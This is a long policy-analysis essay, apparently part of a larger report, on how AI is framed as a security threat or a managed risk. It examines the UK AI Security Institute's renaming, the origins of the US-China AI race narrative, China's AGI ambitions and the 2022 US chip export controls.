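Both threat language and risk language can be about protecting the nation or humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat language about humanity, and Biden's 2023 executive order as mostly risk language about the nation. They prefer risk language because it lets governments take a danger seriously without a permanent emergency, and they hope that AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary politics. They also warn that people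 who constantly hear about diffuse dangers may come to feel that insecurity is normal and start policing themselves. Risk language also suits slow dangers better than fast ones, since a safety margin does little for a company that is about to lose control of a system.

### The 25 American texts

To find out who uses which language, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in their 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from the theory and added more after a first reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

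They mainly contrast Biden's order with the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. For "regulation", the figures were 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission referred to China 696 times. The most common code in the order was "risk", at 42.24%.

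Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that the choice of language depends on the institution. Executive departments tend to talk about managing risk, while defense and security bodies tend to talk about threats, in line with their missions. They also consider whether it depends on the president, but leave the question open. Most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, though his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government mostly used risk language.

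The contrast is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because the two documents differ in more than their authors. They were issued four years apart under different presidents, and ChatGPT came out in between. An executive order also tells agencies what to do, so it is bound to contain a lot of regulation, while the commission's whole subject was national security. The highest figure for "militarization", 43.7%, comes from a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which writes background papers for legislators and has no military mission. The report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and its topic probably explains the figure better than the institution does.

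The sample is also small and hand-picked. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government reports that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample cannot show how common security language is in government as a whole. They report no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. For the dispute over hiring, the biggest gap is that they coded documents, not people, so their results cannot show whether veterans wrote the passages about adversaries. They also did not measure what governments did afterwards, so their central claim, that framing shapes the effects of securitization, rests on theory and historical examples, not the coding.

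Guo and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about institutions using computer analysis of official texts from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The word most closely tied to "safety" in EU texts was "health", as in rules for machinery or medical devices. In American texts it was "robustness", an engineering term for how well a system works under stress, and in Chinese texts it was "stability", in the sense of social order. The American texts include Biden's order, so the results do not independently confirm that Washington talks about risk. Some of the American results also rest on very few words. "Finance", for example, ranks among the most influential terms but appears only six times.

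Guo and Zhang's conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes that risk language will make international agreement easier, because in practice the shared word "safety" leads to a product certificate in the EU, performance testing in the US, and registration with the state in China. On their account, changing the framing would achieve little unless the procedures changed too. But they go too far when they reject the idea that the EU, the US and China are competing over a single asset, because countries that regulate AI differently can still compete for the same chips.

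### When protecting one country protects others

Buzan and Wæver distinguish two ways national and global security can be linked. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the link positive when states agree on what the threat is and what needs protecting, and negative when they see each other as the threat.

Biological weapons are their main example of positive linkage. A government afraid of terrorists might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, or require closer checks on orders for DNA sequences that could be used in weapons. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but other countries would be safer too because viruses cross borders. Governments also share a motive, since none wants private groups to be able to kill on a large scale. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such national measures may be a first step toward international agreements, since a government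 can act alone sooner than it can negotiate. The ban on biological weapons came about this way, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret program.

Guarding model weights is a less obvious case, because keeping them from China helps one country at the other's expense. But it would also keep them from terrorists and might make AI progress less likely to speed up out of control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think a measure aimed at a rival can sometimes benefit humanity. Whether this one does depends on how carefully the company holding the weights behaves and whether China responds by building its own models faster.

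Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use militarization as their example of conflict between the two levels. Governments that expect AI to decide wars will spend more on it, be less careful and find it harder to reach agreements, and a government that fell behind might bomb a rival's data centers. They expect governments to mix these policies according to how much each government fears AI itself, how much it fears other governments, and how large an advantage it expects from being first.

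Two events in 2026 illustrate the idea. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain planned to publish advice on testing models and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. This looks like positive linkage. In June, the Trump administration temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* describes "a major panic" among people outside the US who think about AI policy. This was not strictly negative linkage, because Washington had not called its allies enemies, but the measure still left them feeling less secure.

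### The British institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The change would be hard to translate into Chinese, which has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The renaming is a useful test case because ministers changed how they described an existing body.

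In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but some of it did. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would also not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department would handle those subjects. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias, and said the government had earlier promised that the institute would tackle a wider range of harms.

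In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defense and national security. In his letter, Kyle describes a narrower task, assessing what advanced models can do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses.

The strongest objection from within the AI risk field came from the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It argued that "security" implies an attacker, and that the institute would now look only at harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud. That would be like worrying about who is flying a plane and never checking the plane. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand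 how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". The speech also contained plenty of threat language about hackers and criminals, and called for democracies to keep their lead in AI.

The institute's later work suggests that the Center's fear was misplaced. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" and that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were worried about companies using AI to build their next models.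 The letter used the language of risk to describe a danger that has no perpetrator.

Politicians mix the two languages more freely. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne asks in a single question about "our adversaries" and about AI systems that advance faster than efforts to keep them safe. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries in the world to attack with AI. Yet in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took his historical model from ordinary regulation, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

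The measures announced that day were also fairly ordinary, and none of them required an emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control. The institute cannot even compel companies to hand over their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

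The British case therefore suggests that a security label need not bring threat language or exceptional measures. It is weaker evidence on whether framing matters more than hiring, because the institute also kept many of the same kind of people. *AI Security Institute*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that copies a Wikipedia article, lists Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026 and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Leung had warned in 2018 against taking long-term AI risk to security agencies. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Work on loss of control evidently continued with a GCHQ veteran in charge. But it may have survived because AI risk researchers were there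 to do it, which would be a reason to care who gets hired.

Britain also has less to gain from a race than the US does, and its framing has not persuaded Washington. In September, Burnham offered at the United Nations to help draw up a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

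### What would count against this view

The view would be hard to defend if security institutions reliably turned risk language into threat language. Keeping AI policy in the language of risk would then require keeping it out of those institutions, however carefully people chose their words. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's finding about defense and security bodies suggests that this happens, though the British institute is evidence against it. A better test would compare what civilian and security bodies wrote in the same year about the same danger, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. It would also trace whether a civilian agency's warning came to name an enemy as it moved through a defense ministry.

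Tracking people as they change jobs would test the claim about hiring more directly. If national security veterans kept describing AI as a contest with China after moving to think tanks and AI companies, while their colleagues without security careers did not, their backgrounds would matter more than this view allows. If their language changed with each new job, their employers would matter more than their backgrounds.

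The view would also be less plausible if governments took the same measures whichever language they used. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China a year before it issued the order that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat as a model of risk language.

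## Did the recruits bring the race framing into AI policy?

Some critics blame the hiring of national security professionals for the race framing, the idea that the US and China are in a contest that one side must win. That hiring began in earnest in January 2019, when CSET opened. If the recruits brought in the idea, few people in Washington should have held it before then, and it should have spread from the places where the recruits worked.

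In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology, describes how this might have happened. He writes that AI safety researchers first became interested in controlling computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that in 2021 and 2022 the worry narrowed to China, as a state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Triolo calls CSET "an early driver" of this focus. He says that several of its former officials, by then in the White House and the Commerce Department, heavily influenced the thinking of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

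Triolo's account may well be right about the Biden years, but it starts too late.

### Warnings in 2017 and 2018

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Within two weeks, DigiChina, a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). The following February, DigiChina (2018) reported that the plan had drawn much attention from analysts and the media.

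Much of the reaction to the plan was alarm. Lis Siegel, an Oxford researcher who studies the origins of the race story, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Americans treated the plan as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked them in 1957. Siegel thinks they misread it, because China regarded itself as an underdog in AI and the plan was a "dreamy shopping list" with little about how to carry anything out. Translation added to the alarm. Chinese has no articles, so a line that some readers took to mean that China would be *the* leading AI power could also mean *a* leading one.

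The American security establishment did not need recruits from the AI risk field to respond. Transformer quotes a sponsored article in The Atlantic from that year, in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest over AI with the space race. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". The hires with security backgrounds that Jacobin documented at OpenAI began in 2024.

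Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, probably did more than anyone else to turn the alarm into policy. According to Siegel, Schmidt had once doubted China's prospects, but by late 2017 he was forcefully telling the public that China was winning. Schmidt, who already sat on a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, suggested a national commission on AI and security. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote a letter supporting it, and Schmidt became its chairman. Mattis left office at the turn of 2019, just before CSET opened, so the idea for the commission cannot have come from CSET's staff.

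Siegel's research suggests that this was typical. The stories about AI that caught on in government tended to come from well-known people active in both public life and business. In this case an AI executive brought a story to the Pentagon, whereas the critics describe security officials bringing their assumptions into AI organizations.

Siegel thinks the alarm of 2017 moved AI from the edge of the US-China rivalry to its center, but does not think that Schmidt or anyone else invented the rivalry. President Trump's trade war with China was already starting, and relations were getting worse. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written in Trump's first term, describes "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" and frequent comparisons of AI to an arms race.

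### A timeline of speakers

The table sorts the best-known users of the race framing by career, using the three groups that critics tend to run together.

| When | Who | What they said or did | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Booz Allen and CSIS | Compared the contest over AI to the space race | Defense contractor and security think tank |
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Told intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | Security arguments without a security career |
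| Late 2017 | Eric Schmidt | Said that China was winning, then proposed a commission | Security arguments without a security career |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Told senators that limits on facial recognition would help Chinese rivals | Security arguments without a security career |
| 2019 | Mark Esper, defense secretary | Asked technology companies to work with the military, citing China | Veteran, but never in AI risk work |
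| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI | Schmidt as chairman and many industry figures, with Jason Matheny from the AI risk field |
| 2021–2025 | Biden's White House | Made staying ahead of China the center of AI policy | Veterans such as Sullivan and Tarun Chhabra, plus Matheny and the scholar Ben Buchanan |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" | Security arguments without a security career |
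| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Proposed that democracies pull ahead together and deny rivals chips | Security arguments without a security career |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI | Told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War" | Security arguments without a security career |
| 2025 onward | Trump's AI advisers, led at first by David Sacks | Made American dominance in AI the official goal | Mostly from technology and venture capital |

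Former members of CSET, the group that Triolo blames, appear only in the middle of the table. Most of the speakers were company executives.

Much of this timeline comes from an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation that, under its old name, launched CSET. Transformer therefore had a reason to blame Silicon Valley, not the AI risk field, for the race framing. But it did list CSET, RAND and its own funder among the influences on the Biden administration, and that admission is easier to believe than the rest. The article also draws on a paper that its author, Yi-Ling Lu, wrote with Transformer's editor and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so its agreement with Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work adds little support. The dates are fairly reliable because they rest on public testimony, printed advertisements and other journalists' reporting.

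### What the AI risk field added

Washington had a rival in mind by 2017 but was vague about what winning would mean. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The term for that advantage, "decisive strategic advantage", came from AI risk research. Triolo points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the idea well before ChatGPT, when discussing whether AI developers should work openly, and that he was not writing about rivalry between great powers.

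The AI risk field therefore mainly contributed the idea that the race has a finish line. Helen Toner, then CSET's interim director, explained why this matters in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. AI would be a race, in which second place gets nothing, if the first country to build a self-improving system could never be caught. If AI instead improves steadily and spreads through many uses, the US and China are merely competing, and a small lead matters very little. Toner accepts the word "competition" but thinks it is risky to take for granted that AI is a winner-take-all race.

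Some people in Biden's White House did treat AI as a race. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan had all been at CSET before joining the administration.

Amodei's change of mind is harder to trace to recruits. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that an AI race between the US and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By late 2024 he was proposing an "entente", in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share the benefits if they became democracies, or else face a stronger military. Chhabra, who now runs Anthropic's national security policy, was still in the White House when Amodei wrote this. But Amodei credited the entente strategy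 to a RAND draft, and Matheny had been running RAND since 2022. This is the clearest documented path from an organization led by a recruit to a company's position on China, though RAND was advising the US military on its rivals decades before it hired Matheny.

CSET's own work is mixed evidence. Toner told Wiblin that immigration was one of its first subjects. In 2019 the common view in Washington was that skilled immigrants helped the economy but were purely a risk to national security, because they might leak or steal information. CSET's researchers argued that immigrants also strengthened national security, since American technology depends so heavily on them. They took competition with other countries for granted and used it to argue for openness. But for CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, researchers built a database and a prototype "watchboard" to follow and perhaps forecast AI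 developments in China. Such monitoring can feed a race or correct exaggerated fears of a rival.

The companies' change of tone is easier to explain by what they wanted from government. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that leading AI companies had spent about two years moving from talk of benefits for all humanity to talk of a contest between nations. Werner thinks some of their chief executives sincerely believe that the winner takes all, but also calls competition with China "essentially the only effective" way to win support from both parties for government spending. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer much the same: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

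### One argument for opposite policies

Companies have used the word to support a range of requests. Zuckerberg used it in 2018, when senators were considering regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used it to argue for a bigger Pentagon budget. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years.

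By 2025 the argument had become a regular part of political campaigning. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead." In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

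Other companies have drawn opposite conclusions about how to win the race. Anthropic thinks the US will win by keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says the US wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

The change of president in January 2025 shows which parts of the race framing depended on particular people. Trump kept the framing but replaced the people running AI policy. David Sacks and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, came from venture capital, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology, so selling more chips abroad could be a way to win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) lists the policies justified by the race, starting with the repeal of Biden's basic safety reporting rules for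 AI companies. The Biden version of the framing, with AGI as the finish line and restricting chips as the means of slowing China, lost much of its hold when the officials behind it left.

### Caused, amplified or hired to fit

The recruits do not explain the race framing in American AI policy in general. It was common more than a year before CSET opened, and it continued after the Biden officials left government.

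The claim that they amplified it is harder to dismiss. If it is true, the framing should have grown stronger or changed shape in the offices where recruits worked, then lost some of that shape after they left. This is roughly what happened in the White House between 2021 and 2025. But ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period and would have made any administration think harder about AGI, and Altman had been describing a Chinese AGI program to officials since 2017. The people who amplified the framing also had different backgrounds. Chhabra was a veteran, Buchanan was an academic, and Matheny had come from research on catastrophic risk. If they made AGI the goal of the race, they did so at least partly because they took AI risk research seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that security people corrupted it.

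The remaining explanation is that organizations hired security people because the race framing already dominated Washington and they needed someone officials would listen to. If so, the hiring should have come after the framing, and the recruits should have had standing in government but no single view of China. AI companies mostly hired from 2024 onward, which fits. The founding of CSET also fits, since its funder already wanted to weaken race thinking in Washington. Toner recalled that "China bad" was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on, so anyone who wanted to be heard had good reason to start there.

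Veterans differ about the race. Colin Kahl, who interviewed Chhabra and Sasha Baker in August 2026, was the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. In January 2026 he published *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, which criticizes the government for treating AI as a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor". One article can't show what veterans think on average, but it shows that a career at the Pentagon doesn't always lead someone to adopt the race framing.

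Recruits can be hired because they fit an existing race framing and still amplify it. Someone chosen because officials already worry about China will probably discuss China with them often, and both may become more worried. I would put most weight on hiring for fit at the companies and on amplification in the Biden White House.

None of this settles whether the recruits changed opinion inside the AI risk field. According to online rumors, leading people in the field's policy organizations privately agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. One person who passed the rumors on gave them even odds of being true, and others remembered CSET arguing against exaggerated fears of China. Because nothing is on the record, the rumors cannot count as evidence for either side.

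### Is China racing to AGI?

The race framing could be true even if it came from self-interested executives. The best-known argument that it is false is Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025), which argues that China's government does not seem to be racing. He does call it "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He and Kristy Loke made the case against the framing again in September 2025 in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

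They first point to what Beijing has published. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It mostly aims to get industries to use AI, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests it sees AI as a technology that spreads everywhere rather than a weapon that one country gets first. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

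Even that phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence or "general-purpose" AI, a much less ambitious idea. In a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter noted that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and preferred the second reading. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier documents because it sets national priorities that officials' promotions usually depend on. That is a fair point about the plan's importance, but it doesn't show which meaning its drafters intended.

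Matthew Johnson makes the opposing case in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025). He cites the 2017 plan, Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI, and several city and provincial programs, such as the measures Beijing's city government adopted in 2023 to explore "new paths toward" AGI, including through robots and systems modeled on the brain. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Johnson argues that China pursues advanced research and wide adoption together, so its adoption targets do not prove a lack of interest in AGI.

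That last argument is good, and it weakens the inference that Ó hÉigeartaigh and others draw from the AI+ Initiative. But much of Johnson's evidence depends on the ambiguous term. The passage he quotes from the 2017 plan concerns mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence", and it comes from a section on basic research, where a government would be unlikely to announce a national race. Other passages he cites are about large models for use in factories. A country can also want to lead in AI without believing that the first country to reach AGI will rule everyone else.

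The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is Johnson's most convincing example. The city and national ministries set it up in 2020 to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there and thinks AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world. Transformer notes, as others commonly do, that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one program, which a crash effort to build AGI the American way would require. Zhu's approach would need less computing power, so the absence of such a program rules out only the American kind of race.

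China's companies are more openly ambitious about AGI than its government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Chinese companies have had far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu, another leading Chinese company, had raised around $2 billion when Transformer's article was published, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

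Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into the Chinese military, the least visible part of the picture. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a 2026 forum post, translates an article that PLA Daily, the Chinese army's official newspaper, ran in January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who teach at China's National Defense University, wrote the article. Hu, a retired major general, designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. They give the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in English letters, so they almost certainly mean transformative AI. They argue that the military must make AGI a priority and guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it. They also ask whether humans could control something more intelligent than themselves, and think AI must remain under human oversight.

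So at least some senior Chinese military thinkers take AGI as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. But the translator found no visible follow-up to the army newspaper article, and says Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying and using existing models.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems the right reading of the public record, though it could change. China is plainly competing hard with the US in AI more broadly. In *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), Axios called even that contest "a convenient fiction" because advances spread quickly and any lead is soon worthless. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Rendall and colleagues think that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, through the coding agents that AI engineers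 use, and a lead could matter much more if that continues.

Talk of a race can also help start one. Werner points out that Chinese leaders hear this talk too, and that if they believed American companies' claim that second place means permanent subjection, they would have every reason to catch up or to disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

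## Were chip export controls aimed at China or at AI risk?

The best-documented policy that people from this network helped make is the set of export controls the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the most powerful computer chips, especially those used for AI, and of the machines that make such chips. Sellers needed a license, which officials would normally refuse. Under the foreign direct product rule, the chip restrictions also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory using that technology could not supply them to China either.

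The controls restricted chip sales based on the buyer's country and the chip's performance. Chinese laboratories could not buy Nvidia's best chips and American laboratories could, regardless of their safety practices. The immediate target was plainly China. People still disagree about whether worry over AI risk led officials to choose that target, and whether the controls made a catastrophe more or less likely.

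### Chips and chip-making machines

Helen Toner, CSET's interim director, thinks people confuse two different policies. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, she said that anyone who wants to deny a country something should ask what it will do instead. A country that cannot buy American light bulbs will buy someone else's. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and American companies provide most of the software for designing advanced chips.

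Without foreign chipmaking machines, China cannot build its own advanced chip factories and has to keep buying foreign chips. Toner thinks there is a "really solid case" for controlling the machines and that doing so hardly antagonizes China. She sees more trade-offs in controlling the chips, because a ban ends the sales that keep China dependent, gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own, and leaves Washington with less leverage over them.

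### From CSET's papers to the White House

In January 2019, the month it opened, CSET wrote to the Commerce Department about possible controls on AI exports. Its letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), warned of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democratic countries lost their lead. That December, in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, CSET researchers identified lithography machines as the main chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips. They thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

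The most detailed plan came from Saif Khan, a CSET analyst. His *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) proposed that the US and its allies first deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines, materials and software. China would then still depend on imported chips, which the US and its allies could control narrowly. They would refuse to sell to the Chinese state, its military partners, supercomputing centers and human rights violators, but would "broadly permit" sales for peaceful commercial use. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while state subsidies for China's own industry were about $15 billion a year. Khan feared that a broad ban could do American chipmakers severe and irreparable harm.

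The paper also proposes a measure aimed at AI risk, though it would not restrict American developers. Sellers would report who in "countries of concern" bought AI chips and how many. Governments could then cut off anyone who was developing AI unsafely, in ways that might start a "race to the bottom" on safety, or using it for military purposes.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how such ideas became policy. By 2021 Khan, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all moved from CSET to the White House. Chris McGuire joined them from the national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt had chaired. Matheny held two national security posts while also serving as deputy director of the White House science office, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024).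 Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the controls because he got the departments involved to cooperate. A WIRED report cited by Transformer also traces the work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the science office.

But the group was building on the policies of Trump's first administration, which had cut off the Chinese company Huawei, pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its best chipmaking machines and used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. McGuire told The Wire China that the administration had shown the US had the legal tools. Members of the group were told during the presidential transition to start work on controlling chipmaking machines. They later extended the plan to AI chips made anywhere in the world.

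Buchanan explained the focus on chips in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. In 2020, Dario Amodei and colleagues published "scaling laws" that showed mathematically how AI models improve with more computing power. Buchanan concluded that computing power would decide the contest over AI, and that summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American officials should stop concentrating on data. He said Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" while most of Washington was occupied with Covid-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

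President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, several months before Matheny left for RAND. Officials wanted them in force before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. A former official said China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, "clarified" the need to act quickly, although the controls were not a response to them. The final rule went far beyond Khan's paper. Khan had wanted governments to use the foreign direct product rule "narrowly and judiciously", but the White House used it to cut off a whole country, including its civilian companies.

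### Did the controls feed the race?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that the work on export controls had seemed bad at the time and "likely to exacerbate arms race dynamics". The comment appeared under Larks's forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). Effective altruists had celebrated the controls as a great success, and this was one reason Habryka came to think their future work on AI policy would probably do net harm. A bigger reason was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist.

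Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, went further and argued that export controls are sufficient to start an arms race, because they are a declaration of hostility and also force the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from racing. Tadepalli concluded that AI policy people who support the controls must find an arms race acceptable. Khan's paper partly answers this conclusion by presenting narrow controls as a way to "preempt arms races" by keeping dangerous technology from spreading. But Khan was defending a narrower policy than the one Biden adopted.

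Toner responds to such criticism by saying that relations were already bad. She said that Chinese leaders had assumed by 2015 that the US would try to deny them technology, and that Trump's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed it. On that view, controlling the machines probably changed little. Toner is less sure about the chip controls, which she thinks had at least some effect. She recalls that China's initial response was restrained, whereas The Wire China describes a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The two accounts are compatible because those restrictions came later. Toner and Habryka mostly disagree about how much the controls worsened an existing rivalry, and neither has a way to measure it.

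The controls' defenders in the AI risk field also say that the controls slowed China without speeding up the US. This distinguishes the controls from Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, which needed an enormous American building program. The distinction weakens when chips are scarce. CNAS (2026), the think tank run by Anthropic trustee Richard Fontaine, pointed out in May that chip suppliers could not keep up with demand, so every chip sold to China is "one fewer available to U.S. companies and democratic allies". CNAS was arguing for the controls, but the same shortage gives anyone who wants AI development to slow down everywhere a reason to doubt them, because the chips that China cannot buy go to companies that are racing each other.

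### CSET's research on China

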